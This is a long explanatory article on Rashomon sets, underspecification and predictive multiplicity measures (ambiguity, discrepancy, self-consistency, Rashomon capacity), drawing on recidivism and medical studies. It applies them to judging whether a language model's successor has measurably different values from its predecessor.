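# Predictive multiplicity and the Rashomon set in comparing an AI model's values with its successor's

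## Why equally good models disagree, and what that has to do with a model's successor

Two machine-learning models can do equally well on every test their developers run and still give different answers in particular cases. The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind that perform about as well as a baseline model, usually the one in use. Researchers who study fairness in automated decisions use the term predictive multiplicity when models in that set make conflicting predictions. These ideas were developed for fairly simple models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay or a defendant will reoffend. They also apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, particularly when a developer replaces one model with the next.

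Suppose a company has used a model for a year and plans to move to its successor. Its staff put 500 questions to both models, all of them questions without a correct answer, and the successor answers 60 of them differently. Someone now has to say whether the model's values have changed. The count of 60 does not settle it. Had the developer trained the old model a second time, on the same data and by the same method, the second copy might have differed from the first on 55 of the questions. The successor would then stand hardly further from its predecessor than a mere rerun would have. If the second copy had differed on only 5, most of the 60 would need another explanation, probably something the developer changed on purpose. (The figures are invented.)

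The comparison with a rerun is easy to skip, and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that skipped it for a while. The researchers had been concluding that one way of training was worse than another from a single run of each, assuming without checking that a repeat would give the same score. They liken the missing step to calibrating a ruler by measuring one object twice before claiming that two objects differ in length. When they repeated the training runs, the spread between them was roughly twice the error bar that people usually quote.

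### What "values" means here

"Values" here means only the tendencies an outsider can measure, namely what a model favours, refuses or discloses when asked. A value question is a prompt that has no scored correct answer and whose answer shows one of those tendencies. Asking whether a town should spend spare money on a library or a sports ground shows what a model favours. Asking for help reading a partner's private messages shows whether it refuses. A prompt tests disclosure when the honest reply includes something unwelcome, such as that the model never ran the check the user wanted. A sum or a question about the boiling point of ethanol is not a value question, because anyone can mark the answer.

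The word "tendency" matters in that definition because language models normally pick their words partly by chance, so an unchanged model may refuse a request on Monday and comply on Tuesday. The comparison should therefore be between rates, such as 17 refusals in 20 attempts. A developer can establish that a successor refuses more often than its predecessor without taking a position on whether either model holds its values in any deeper sense, or has inner states at all.

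### Recipes, runs and seeds

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, a network starts with random weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and adjusts them to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer trains the base model further on example conversations and on judgements of which answers are better. Most of the deliberate teaching about refusals and manners happens in this stage.

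The developer chooses the data, the network architecture and the training procedure, which together make up the recipe. A training run is one execution of the recipe. Even with the recipe fixed, a run involves random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order in which the data arrive. Computers generate these choices from a starting number called the seed, so changing only the seed gives a different run of the same recipe.

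What a seed controls varies from study to study. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used 150 models, made from 25 data recipes with three pre-training seeds per recipe and two post-training seeds per resulting base model. A "data recipe" in that paper covers only the pre-training text, so the term is narrower than "recipe" here. The pre-training seed set both the starting weights and the order of the data, while the post-training seed set only the order of the examples. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), the post-training seed also controlled the starting values of the small add-on matrices that the training adjusted, and the answers that the model sampled during reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for the answers it produces.

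Training twice from the same seed does not guarantee the same model. Graphics processors can do the same arithmetic in a different order each time, and the resulting rounding differences add up over a long run. When Chang and colleagues repeated a pre-training run from its own seed, the new models' refusals were barely more similar to the original's than those from a run with a different seed. It is therefore safer to think in terms of runs than seeds, since a developer can set only the part of a run's randomness that comes from the seed.

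*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, sorts the choices behind a model into three kinds. Developers make intentional choices knowing roughly what the effect will be. They make conventional choices by copying a popular setting without checking that it suits the task. Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, have effects that nobody can predict before training ends. Most real choices mix the three. All three kinds usually change at once between a model and its successor, whereas rerunning the old training recipe changes only the arbitrary choices, so a rerun is a sensible baseline for comparing the two models.

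### Breiman's Rashomon effect

The name "Rashomon" comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses agree on the facts of an incident but give very different accounts of what happened. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed it for a problem in statistics. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, attacked his colleagues' habit of assuming a formula by which nature produces the data, fitting it, and then reading off which factors matter. He imagined two statisticians who fit different formulas to the same data. Both are satisfied after running the customary checks, but they reach different conclusions about how the world works.

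Breiman's main example is a regression, an equation that predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of variables. With 30 variables to choose from, there are about 140,000 ways to pick five. A statistician normally keeps the five with the smallest error, but many other sets of five will usually come within 1 per cent of that error. Breiman printed three possible equations of this sort, which use 14 different variables in total. Only one variable appears in more than one equation, and its weight is −0.6 in one and −13.2 in another. A reader would draw a different conclusion from each equation about which variables matter, even though their errors are almost the same.

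He found the same with other methods. Removing a random 2 or 3 per cent of the training data could give him a quite different decision tree (a model that works through a series of yes–no questions) with almost the same error on test data. He also once trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. This is the closest early precedent for the question of successors, since it retrained a network with new seeds twenty-odd years ago. But it is an anecdote that he describes in only two sentences, and the network was tiny by later standards.

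Breiman took this as a warning about explanation. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that if many different models are equally good, Breiman's opponents cannot work out which one generated the data. One remedy Breiman suggested was to combine many competing models instead of trusting any single one.

### From explanations to decisions about people

Two equations can use different variables and still make the same prediction for everyone, for instance when the variables rise and fall together. The Rashomon effect is then a problem for a scientist who wants an explanation, but not for the people whose outcomes are predicted. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) studies the case where equally good models make different predictions for the same person.

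Suppose a bank tests two models on 1,000 past loans and each misjudges 100 of them, so they are equally accurate. If 60 of those mistakes are shared, each model makes 40 mistakes that the other avoids. Because the only possible predictions are "will repay" and "will not", the models disagree on 80 borrowers. When a self-employed decorator applies for a loan, one model gives most weight to steady income and rejects her, while the other gives most weight to her clean repayment record and approves her. Whether she gets the loan depends on which model the bank picked, and their accuracy gave it no reason to prefer either. If the bank refuses her, it will give her uneven income as the reason, although an equally accurate model would have approved her.

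Marx and colleagues make the same point about predicting whether offenders will commit further crimes, where the stakes are higher. In one real dataset, a model only 1 per cent less accurate than the best one reversed the prediction for over 17 per cent of people. They suggest that a decision-maker might ignore the predictions for those people or decline to use the model. They also want developers to report this disagreement as routinely as test error, and they argue that people whose outcome depends on the choice of model should have a say in that choice.

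This argument applies fairly directly to language models, with one difference. The bank will eventually learn whether the decorator's neighbours repaid, so it can score its models on the kind of prediction it cares about. Nobody ever learns the right answer to a value question, so "equally good" has to mean equally good at something else, such as coding, mathematics or factual recall, and the answers to value questions go unscored.

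### Why training leaves some behaviour open

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* how equally good models come to disagree. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that the training didn't use. They compare this to a set of equations with too few conditions to determine the unknowns. For example, two numbers that add up to 10 might be 5 and 5, or 9 and 1. Both pairs have the right sum, but the difference between the numbers is 0 in one pair and 8 in the other.

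The group, mostly at Google, tested this on working systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They kept the training procedure fixed, varied arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and confirmed that the resulting models scored alike on the ordinary test. They then ran stress tests of behaviour the ordinary test did not cover, and the models diverged in every application they tried.

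For successors, the most important point D'Amour and colleagues make is the contrast between underspecification and failures caused by misleading training data. They mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink doctors had used to mark lesions they thought were cancerous. Any model trained on those images has reason to learn the same habit, so rerunning the training would not remove it. An underspecified behaviour, by contrast, varies from run to run.

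Applying this distinction to a successor's values goes beyond what they tested. If the developer has added post-training data that reward caution, every run of the new recipe should be more cautious, and the change is due to the recipe. If runs of either recipe vary widely on some question, a difference between predecessor and successor on that question may depend only on which run the developer happened to ship. Unscored behaviour need not be random, because where nearly all the training text leans one way, every run may lean that way without anybody having intended it. The only way to find out is to train more than once and compare the runs. *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a report on a very small Turkish language model, describes three runs on identical data that deflected 4.2, 8.8 and 9.1 per cent of the time.

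The developer also partly determines what counts as a value question. If a company won't release any model that fails a fixed list of refusal tests, the prompts on that list become part of the performance measure, and every model eligible for release will pass them. Those models are more likely to disagree on prompts that nobody thought to list.

### A recent and partial connection

Developers have a new reason to care about succession because models now do part of the work of building the next ones. Anthropic set out to track this in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, the company's model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, where "leads" means that the model completes most of a task while a human supervises. Anthropic's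 own models made the ratings, and the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. METR published an outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

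Research on equally good models has so far had little connection to research on language models' values. D'Amour and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that underspecification, Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity are closely related. Five years later, only about 24 per cent of the papers that Ganesh and colleagues reviewed dealt with any form of multiplicity beyond conflicting predictions and conflicting explanations. Researchers who study language models have begun to vary seeds, but often only to check some other result. For example, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* repeats its experiments on one political attribute with three seeds, in an appendix on robustness. Chang and colleagues, in a preprint dated October 2026, wrote that to their knowledge nobody had yet tested whether a second pre-training run on the same data, given the same safety training, would share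 the first one's weak points.

No published study appears to have gathered a group of equally good retrained models around a language model in use and tested whether its actual successor falls inside the group. Cost is an obvious obstacle. Ganesh and colleagues note that training several models is expensive, particularly large ones, and a developer that has just paid for one run of a frontier model is unlikely to want to pay for more just to have a basis for comparison.

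## How the set of equally good models is defined

Before a developer can gather a group of equally good models, someone has to decide which models belong in it. Marx and colleagues wrote down a rule that later researchers have mostly kept, with small changes. They call the result the epsilon-level set, which is another name for the Rashomon set:

S(ε) = { h ∈ H : M(h) ≤ M(h₀) + ε }

Read aloud, this is "the set of all models h in the class H whose error M is at most epsilon more than the error of the baseline model h₀". H is the model class, meaning all the models under consideration. In their study it held every linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of facts about a person, as a regression does, and predicts "will reoffend" if the total is high enough. M is the performance measure, where lower is better. They used the share of people in the training data whose outcome the model gets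 wrong. Epsilon is the tolerance. In one of their datasets the baseline was wrong about 32.7 per cent of people, so with a tolerance of one percentage point, the set included any linear classifier with an error of 33.7 per cent or less. The rival that reversed so many of the baseline's predictions had an error of 33.6 per cent, just within the limit.

The rule sets a maximum error but no minimum, so a model that makes fewer mistakes than the baseline also belongs to the set, however much better it is. This never came up for Marx and colleagues, because their baseline was the linear classifier with the fewest training errors, which they found by exact search. The baseline for a language model is whichever version the company released, and better models of the same kind very probably exist. "Equally good" therefore means something closer to "not appreciably worse". A successor that beats its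 predecessor at everything still belongs to the set, provided that H is wide enough to include its architecture.

Even a tolerance of zero can leave more than one model in the set. Marx and colleagues give a toy problem with 100 points in four groups of 25. Four linear classifiers each get a different group wrong, and no linear classifier does better. All four have an error of 25 per cent, but any two disagree about 50 points.

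Researchers also differ over which data to score the models on. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) notes that they tend to adapt the definition to their purpose, some using the training examples and others using examples the models have not seen. Marx and colleagues could use training data because their simple classifiers did almost as well on new people (33.4 per cent error on the dataset above). A large neural network can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones, so unseen examples are the better choice for language models.

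### Choosing the tolerance

The tolerance is usually above zero because measured error is only an estimate. A model that comes second on the available data may be the best one in use, and Marx and colleagues argue that ruling it out over a tiny difference is indefensible. They recommend a tolerance large enough that the set probably includes the model that will do best in deployment. To find that tolerance, a developer can calculate a confidence interval for performance on new data, for instance by recomputing the score on many random resamples of the examples. Another option is a generalisation bound, a theorem that limits how much a model's error on new cases is likely to differ from its training error.

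In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each network design for each type of medical scan. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer, and the most accurate one served as the reference. Lockfisch and colleagues then calculated how far a copy's accuracy had to fall below the reference's before a statistical test would reject the hypothesis that the two were equally accurate, where many researchers would have picked a round figure such as 1 per cent. Only two of the 1,000 networks in their main experiments fell that far. Accuracy varied by up to 16 per cent among copies of one design for reading breast ultrasounds, but the test did not show any copy to be worse than the best.

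That last result shows a weakness in the method, because the tolerance depends on the number of test cases as well as on the models. By the usual formula, a model that answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 82 to 95 per cent. If it answers 9,000 out of 10,000 correctly, the interval shrinks to about 89.4 to 90.6 per cent. A company that tests on few questions will therefore get a large set of "equally good" models, which makes it easier for a successor to look ordinary. It seems sensible to cap the tolerance at the largest drop in performance users would accept, even if the statistical test allows more.

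Some researchers use a proportional tolerance instead of a fixed one. *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) admits any model whose error is at most (1 + ε) times the best model's. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, a best error of 2 per cent allows errors up to 2.1 per cent, and a best error of 40 per cent allows errors up to 42 per cent. A fixed tolerance of one percentage point would allow errors up to 3 per cent and 41 per cent, so a model could make 50 per cent more errors than the best model in the first case but only 2.5 per cent more in the second.

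Each of these choices can be disputed, so it is safer to report results for a range of tolerances. Marx and colleagues calculated their results for every possible tolerance. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) used values from 0.001 to 0.02, and Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, used values from 0 to 0.04. If a successor falls inside the set at 0.02 but outside it at 0.005, readers need to know that the result depends on the tolerance.

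Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, found that the number of models inside the tolerance isn't a reliable sign of how much they disagree. They trained pools of 100 networks and kept those within a tolerance of the best in each pool. Changing only the starting weights often made accuracy vary widely, so fewer networks qualified, but those that did often disagreed more. Changing only the order of the training data generally gave larger sets whose members were more alike.

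### A set around a baseline, or a set of reruns

Listing every member of the set for a complicated model is generally intractable, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026). In practice, researchers work with an empirical Rashomon set, a finite collection of models they have trained.

*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) sets out both versions. The first is the set around a baseline, much as Marx and colleagues defined it. For the second, a researcher runs a randomised training procedure several times and keeps every model whose error is at most epsilon. Here epsilon is the highest acceptable error, say 10 per cent, rather than a tolerance around a baseline. Heilmann and colleagues describe a common compromise, in which the researcher retrains from new random starting points,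 keeping only models within the tolerance around a baseline, until there are enough.

The choice between the full set and a set of reruns matters a great deal for value questions. If H contains every possible setting of a language model's billions of weights, it must contain models that match the baseline on coding and mathematics but would spend the town's spare money on the sports ground where the baseline prefers the library. A developer could probably make one with a little extra training. Nearly every value question would therefore count as unsettled over the full set. That would be true of any large language model, so it would give no information about a particular successor. The empirical set is much more useful here because it includes only models that a training procedure has produced, although the developer then has to decide which model's recipe to rerun.

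Dropping the baseline also means that no model in the collection is special. Watson-Daniels and colleagues prove that any two models drawn from the same randomised procedure have the same expected disagreement with a third model. On this view, the released model is one random draw that the company kept. The result would not hold if the company trained five models and released the best, because the best of five is not a random draw.

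### Several measures at once

Ganesh and colleagues object that most studies judge models by loss alone, the quantity that training pushes down, although developers choose between models on other grounds too. For them, a good model is one that passes the developer's selection criteria and is therefore likely to reach users. Their definition allows any number of performance measures, each with its own tolerance. If the gap on each measure is a simple difference, as in their example for accuracy, two models h and h′ belong to the same Rashomon set when, for every measure j,

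|Mⱼ(h) − Mⱼ(h′)| ≤ εⱼ

Two models count as equally good if they differ on each measure by no more than the tolerance for that measure. For example, a developer might require accuracy to be within one percentage point and response time within 50 milliseconds.

The vertical bars take the absolute value of the gap, so this rule excludes a model that is much better than its partner as well as one that is much worse. This makes the rule awkward to apply to successors, which companies build to be better. The rule also compares models in pairs, and the pairs don't always combine into a single set. With a tolerance of one point, models scoring 80 and 81 count as equally good, and so do models scoring 81 and 82, but models scoring 80 and 82 do not. Comparing every model with one fixed baseline solves this second problem.

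Adding measures shrinks the set, but usually not to a single model. Marx and colleagues took the models within 1 per cent of their baseline and compared how equally they treated African-Americans and other groups. They found 102 models within 1 per cent of the best on that criterion too.

Heilmann and colleagues adopted this definition for federated learning, in which organisations such as hospitals train a model together without sharing their data. Their experiments measured only accuracy, but they faced a closely related problem because each participant scores the models on its own records. In one worked example, three participants with 1,000, 500 and 500 records compare two models, with a tolerance of 0.002. The gaps in accuracy are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.003. The average gap, weighted by number of records, is 0.0015, so the models count as equally good overall, even though the third participant's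 gap exceeds the tolerance. If every participant has to agree, the models no longer count as equally good. Heilmann and colleagues warn that this stricter requirement can leave the set empty.

### What "equally good" could mean for a language model

Training loss is the simplest candidate, because every developer already records it. For a base model, it measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the Rashomon effect in terms of this training objective. But a model that predicts text well may not be a good assistant, and two models' losses are hard to compare if the developer has changed the training text or how the software splits it into pieces. Marx and colleagues also warn about using a stand-in for the measure people care about. Models that are close on the stand-in may be far apart on the real measure,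 so the set can make good models seem to disagree more or less than they do.

Capability benchmarks are closer to what customers pay for. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) comes closest to a published example. It defines the set by test error relative to a reference model, and applies it to language models fine-tuned for narrow tasks such as recognising paraphrases. Those tasks have correct answers and a single error rate. A general assistant needs a group of benchmarks, which raises the same problem as in the federated example. An average can hide a serious loss in one subject, but few models may qualify if the developer requires a match in every subject.

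A human-preference score comes from showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. It probably captures more of what users notice than any benchmark does, but raters also react to what a model refuses and discloses. Someone who asks for comments on a weak business plan may prefer the model that praises it to the one that points out the missing costs. If a developer limits the set to models with similar preference scores, it has already selected them partly for their values.

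### The circularity problem

Suppose a company tests every retrained model on 200 value questions and admits to the set only those whose refusal rate is within 2 percentage points of the baseline's. Refusal rates in the set can then span at most 4 points, whatever the training does. If the successor refuses 5 points more often than its predecessor, the company will conclude that the successor's values have changed more than normal variation would explain. But the company's own rule limited that variation, and it would have excluded reruns that refused 6 points more often even if they were common.

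Models in the set are guaranteed to agree only on what the rule scores, which here is the overall refusal rate. Two models that each refuse 60 of the 200 questions might refuse entirely different ones and so disagree on 120. A rule that required the same answer to each question would leave no disagreement to measure.

Leaving safety out altogether makes the set too broad. A copy of the model made without refusal training may write code and solve equations as well as the baseline, so it would belong to the set. No responsible company would release it, so it fails Ganesh and colleagues' test of being likely to reach users. Including it would also widen the range of refusal rates so much that almost any successor would look normal.

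A reasonable middle course is to make a minimum safety standard a condition of membership and to measure values with separate questions:

{ h ∈ H : Mⱼ(h) ≤ Mⱼ(h₀) + εⱼ for every capability measure j, and U(h) ≤ u }

Here U is the share of plainly dangerous requests that a model fulfils, such as requests for instructions to make a nerve agent, and u is a fixed ceiling. The capability conditions compare each model with the baseline, but the safety condition uses only the ceiling, so it removes unacceptable models without forcing the rest to resemble the baseline. This definition extends Ganesh and colleagues' idea of using several criteria and appears to be untested on language models.

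The invented figures below show how it would work with a tolerance of one percentage point on each benchmark and a safety ceiling of 2 per cent.

| Model | Coding problems solved (%) | Maths problems solved (%) | Dangerous requests fulfilled (%) | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70.0 | 80.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Rerun A | 70.4 | 79.6 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Rerun B | 73.0 | 82.5 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Rerun C | 71.5 | 77.9 | 0.9 | No: maths too low |
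| Rerun D | 70.2 | 80.3 | 6.0 | No: above the safety ceiling |

Rerun B qualifies because the capability conditions are one-sided. The two-sided rule would exclude it for scoring too far above the baseline. Rerun C would qualify if the company averaged the two benchmarks, since its average is 74.7 and the baseline's is 75. Rerun D would qualify if there were no safety condition.

Safety tests and value questions can never be perfectly separated. For example, training a model to refuse nerve-agent recipes may also make it warier about pesticides. Value questions close to the safety tests will therefore probably show less variation than distant ones, and a developer should report the two groups separately. It should assign questions to the groups before seeing any results, so that it can't move a question with an embarrassing result from one group to the other.

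The safety test can also be abused. Ganesh and colleagues describe studies in which searching among many good models found some that met a fairness measure without being fair more broadly. Similarly, a company that retrains until some model passes a fixed list of dangerous requests could end up with one that passes without being safe more broadly, so the test needs prompts that were not used in training or selection. Choosing the ceiling is also a judgement, so the company should report results for a range of ceilings, as it does for the tolerance.

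## Ambiguity, discrepancy and other measures of disagreement

Once a developer has settled which models count as equally good, it can measure how far they disagree. Marx and colleagues proposed two measures, both of which compare the models in the set with the baseline. Ambiguity, or α, is the share of cases on which at least one model in the set contradicts the baseline. Discrepancy, or D, is the largest share of cases on which any single model contradicts it. For n cases, x₁ to xₙ, the formulas are

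α(ε) = (1/n) Σᵢ max_{h ∈ S(ε)} 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

D(ε) = max_{h ∈ S(ε)} (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so here it marks the cases where h contradicts the baseline. The formulas differ only in the order of the maximum and the average. The formula for α takes the maximum over models for each case and then averages over cases, while the formula for D averages over cases for each model and then takes the maximum over models.

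The toy problem with 100 points shows how much the order matters. Classifier 1, the baseline, gets the first group of 25 points wrong, classifier 2 gets the second group wrong, and so on. In the table, a 1 means that the classifier disagrees with the baseline on that group.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Classifier 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
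| Classifier 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Largest entry in column | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Each rival contradicts the baseline on 50 points, so D is 50 per cent. For each point, at least one rival contradicts the baseline, so α is 100 per cent. D cannot exceed α, because every point on which the most divergent rival contradicts the baseline also counts towards α.

The two measures are useful to different people. A borrower whom the bank has turned down wants to know whether some equally good model would have approved her, and α is the share of people whose decision would change under at least one such model. A developer replacing its model can choose only one new model, so it cares more about D, the most churn (changed predictions) that any replacement from the set could cause.

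### How accuracy limits discrepancy

Two accurate models can't disagree very often, and Marx and colleagues turned this into a bound:

D(ε) ≤ 2M(h₀) + ε

In words, D is at most twice the baseline's error plus the tolerance. They prove it with the triangle inequality, but counting mistakes is enough. If the baseline and a rival give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so the share of questions on which they disagree can't exceed the sum of their errors, M(h₀) + M(h). Since the rival belongs to the set, M(h) is at most M(h₀) + ε, so the sum is at most 2M(h₀) + ε. This holds for every rival in the set, including the one that disagrees most.

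In the toy problem, the baseline's error is 25 per cent and the tolerance is zero, so D can be at most 50 per cent. It reaches that limit because no two of the classifiers share a mistake. When models do share mistakes, D falls below the limit. For yes-or-no predictions, the share of cases on which two models disagree is the sum of their error rates minus twice the share that both get wrong.

Marx and colleagues conclude that a less accurate baseline leaves more room for disagreement, and they recommend measuring α and D around the best baseline available. The bound does not limit α in the same way, because a different model can disagree with the baseline on each case. In the toy problem, α reached 100 per cent although every classifier was right three times out of four. The bound also doesn't help with value questions, where there are no mistakes to count.

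### The recidivism study

Marx and colleagues then measured α and D on real data. They built eight datasets from three collections of US criminal records: the news organisation ProPublica's data on COMPAS, a commercial tool for scoring defendants' risk of reoffending; a government survey of felony defendants in large urban counties; and a study of prisoners released in 1994. The datasets held between 5,380 and 114,522 records, each with about 20 facts about a person, such as age and number of previous offences. Depending on the dataset, the task was to predict a new arrest, a new arrest for a violent or drug-related offence, or a failure to appear in court. They repeated records of the rarer outcome until both were equally common, and kept a fifth of the data for testing.

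To find D on each dataset, they searched for the model within the tolerance that disagreed most with the baseline. To find α, they took one person at a time and fitted the most accurate classifier whose prediction for that person differed from the baseline's. If that classifier's error was within the tolerance, the person counted towards α.

With a tolerance of one percentage point, between 4 and 53 per cent of people could receive a conflicting prediction, depending on the dataset. On the COMPAS data for any new arrest, ambiguity (α) was 44 per cent and discrepancy (D) was 17 per cent. The bound allowed a discrepancy of up to 66.4 per cent (twice the baseline's 32.7 per cent error, plus 1), so the models must have shared many of their mistakes. The formula for yes-or-no predictions implies that the baseline and the rival furthest from it made the same mistake on roughly a quarter of people.

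One of the fitted classifiers shows why α was so much higher than D. It had the same error as the baseline (32.7 per cent on the training data and 33.4 per cent on the test data), and the two differed on fewer than 1 per cent of the training cases. But the baseline predicted that a certain person would be arrested again, and this classifier predicted that the person would not be. A developer who saw only how rarely the two disagreed would probably treat them as interchangeable, even though the choice between them determined that person's prediction. With enough such classifiers, each changing the predictions for a few different people, α can become large while D stays small.

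Ambiguity also varied by race. On the data for violent reoffending, 72.9 per cent of African-Americans could receive a conflicting prediction, compared with 37.2 per cent of Caucasians. An average over everyone hides gaps like this, so α is worth calculating separately for each group of people and, by the same reasoning, for each kind of question.

### When the prediction is a probability

The formulas above treat a prediction as yes or no, but many models produce a probability, and two models can give the same yes-or-no answers with very different probabilities. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) gives an example in which one model puts a person's risk at 9.3 per cent and another puts it at 40 per cent. Both are below 50 per cent, so both models predict "no", and the difference would not count towards α or D.

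Their solution is to choose a threshold, δ, and count a conflict whenever a model's probability differs from the baseline's by at least that much:

α(ε, δ) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ max_{h ∈ S(ε)} |h(xᵢ) − h₀(xᵢ)| ≥ δ ]

D(ε, δ) = max_{h ∈ S(ε)} (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ |h(xᵢ) − h₀(xᵢ)| ≥ δ ]

The two estimates for the person in the example are about 31 points apart, so the person counts as a conflict when δ is 0.2 but not when it is 0.35. The right threshold depends on the use, since a 10-point difference may change a patient's treatment but not affect a marketing campaign. Watson-Daniels and colleagues also report each person's viable prediction range, which runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any model in the set gives. This range shows how much the models differ, while α shows only whether they differ by more than δ.

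They tested the method on seven datasets from medicine, lending and criminal justice. The figures below are for three of them, with a tolerance of 1 per cent and a threshold of 20 points.

| Prediction task | α | D |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnoea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| New arrest (COMPAS) | 51.4% | 5.4% |

Sleep apnoea has by far the highest α of the three and the lowest D. Almost every patient's estimate could move by 20 points under some equally good model, but no single model moved more than about one patient in 80. Taken at face value, these figures mean it would take roughly 80 different models to move everyone counted in α. A clinic switching from one good model to another would see few large changes, although almost none of its individual estimates would be settled.

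The COMPAS figures differ from the 44 and 17 per cent in the recidivism study partly because a conflict is defined differently here, and partly because Watson-Daniels and colleagues defined the set by training loss instead of error rate. They found that both measures change considerably with the choice of performance metric. The group most affected can also change. For predictions of a new arrest, α was 98 per cent for Hispanic people, 49 per cent for Caucasians and 39 per cent for African-Americans, whereas African-Americans were worse affected than Caucasians in the earlier study of violent reoffending.

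Watson-Daniels and colleagues also found that the models disagreed most often about cases where the baseline's estimate was near 50 per cent and about people whose records resembled few others. With artificial data, α rose from 1 to 21 per cent as the researchers made the two outcomes harder to tell apart, and it was higher for a minority group whose pattern differed from the majority's.

### Measures without a baseline

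Both α and D are defined relative to a baseline. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi, 2021) instead defines a case as ambiguous if any two models in the set conflict. This gives the same α as long as the baseline belongs to the set, because if two models give different answers, at least one of them must differ from the baseline. The choice of baseline does affect D. If no model differs from the baseline on more than 10 per cent of cases, two of the others could still differ from each other on up to 20 per cent, so D could be up to twice as large with one of them as the baseline.

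Ali and colleagues also explain what disagreement means, using an example in which two classifiers are each 80 per cent accurate and disagree on 29 per cent of cases. They attribute mistakes on the cases where models disagree mainly to uncertainty about which model is best, which more data or a better kind of model could reduce. Mistakes that all the models make, in their account, come from noise in the data, such as a reliable borrower losing his job. This distinction holds only if the class of models is flexible enough for the problem. If every model is too simple, they can all be wrong for the same avoidable reason.

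If no model in a collection has a special status, the natural summary is average pairwise disagreement. For K models, this is

[2 / (K(K − 1))] Σ_{j<k} (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h_j(xᵢ) ≠ h_k(xᵢ)]

which you get by finding the share of cases on which each pair of models differs and averaging over all the pairs. It estimates how much two models drawn at random from the collection would typically disagree. By contrast, α and D describe the worst that could happen, and a single strange model can raise either of them a great deal.

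Self-consistency gives the same information one case at a time. Cooper and colleagues introduced it in 2024 for models trained by one procedure on different samples of the data, and *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* extends it to any finite collection. If r of the K models answer "yes" to case x and the rest answer "no", the self-consistency of x is

SC(x) = 1 − r(K − r) / [K(K − 1)/2]

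The numerator counts the pairs of models that disagree and the denominator counts all the pairs, so SC(x) is the probability that two models picked at random agree about x. If ten models split nine to one, 9 of the 45 pairs disagree and self-consistency is 80 per cent. If they split five to five, 25 pairs disagree and it is 44 per cent. Both cases would add equally to α, although only the first has a clear majority answer. The average of 1 − SC(x) over all cases is the average pairwise disagreement.

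The same study also proves a worst-case bound for self-consistency, similar to the earlier one for D. If r of the K models get a case wrong, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about it, and the total number of disagreeing pairs is largest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible over the cases. For example, 78 models with an average error of 30 per cent could agree with each other as little as 57 per cent of the time.

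Rashomon capacity, which Hsu and Calmon proposed in 2022 and Banerjee and colleagues class as information-theoretic, measures how far apart the models' probabilities for a case are. It is based on how much information a model's probabilities give about which model produced them. There is no such information if all the models give the same probabilities, and there is more the further apart the probabilities are. The measure is 2 raised to the number of bits of information, with the models weighted to make that number as large as possible. For a yes-or-no question, it runs from 1 (all the models give the same probability) to 2 (one is certain of "yes" and another is certain of "no"). Two models that put the chance at 90 and 10 per cent score about 1.44, and two that put it at 60 and 40 per cent score about 1.02. Both pairs would count equally as disagreements if you looked only at yes-or-no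 answers. Because of the weighting, one extreme pair among 100 models is enough to give a high score, so Rashomon capacity doesn't show how common the disagreement is.

### Why ambiguity grows with the number of models

A case counts towards α if at least one model contradicts the baseline on it, so adding models can raise α but never lower it. If a developer estimates α by retraining, the estimate depends on the number of retraining runs.

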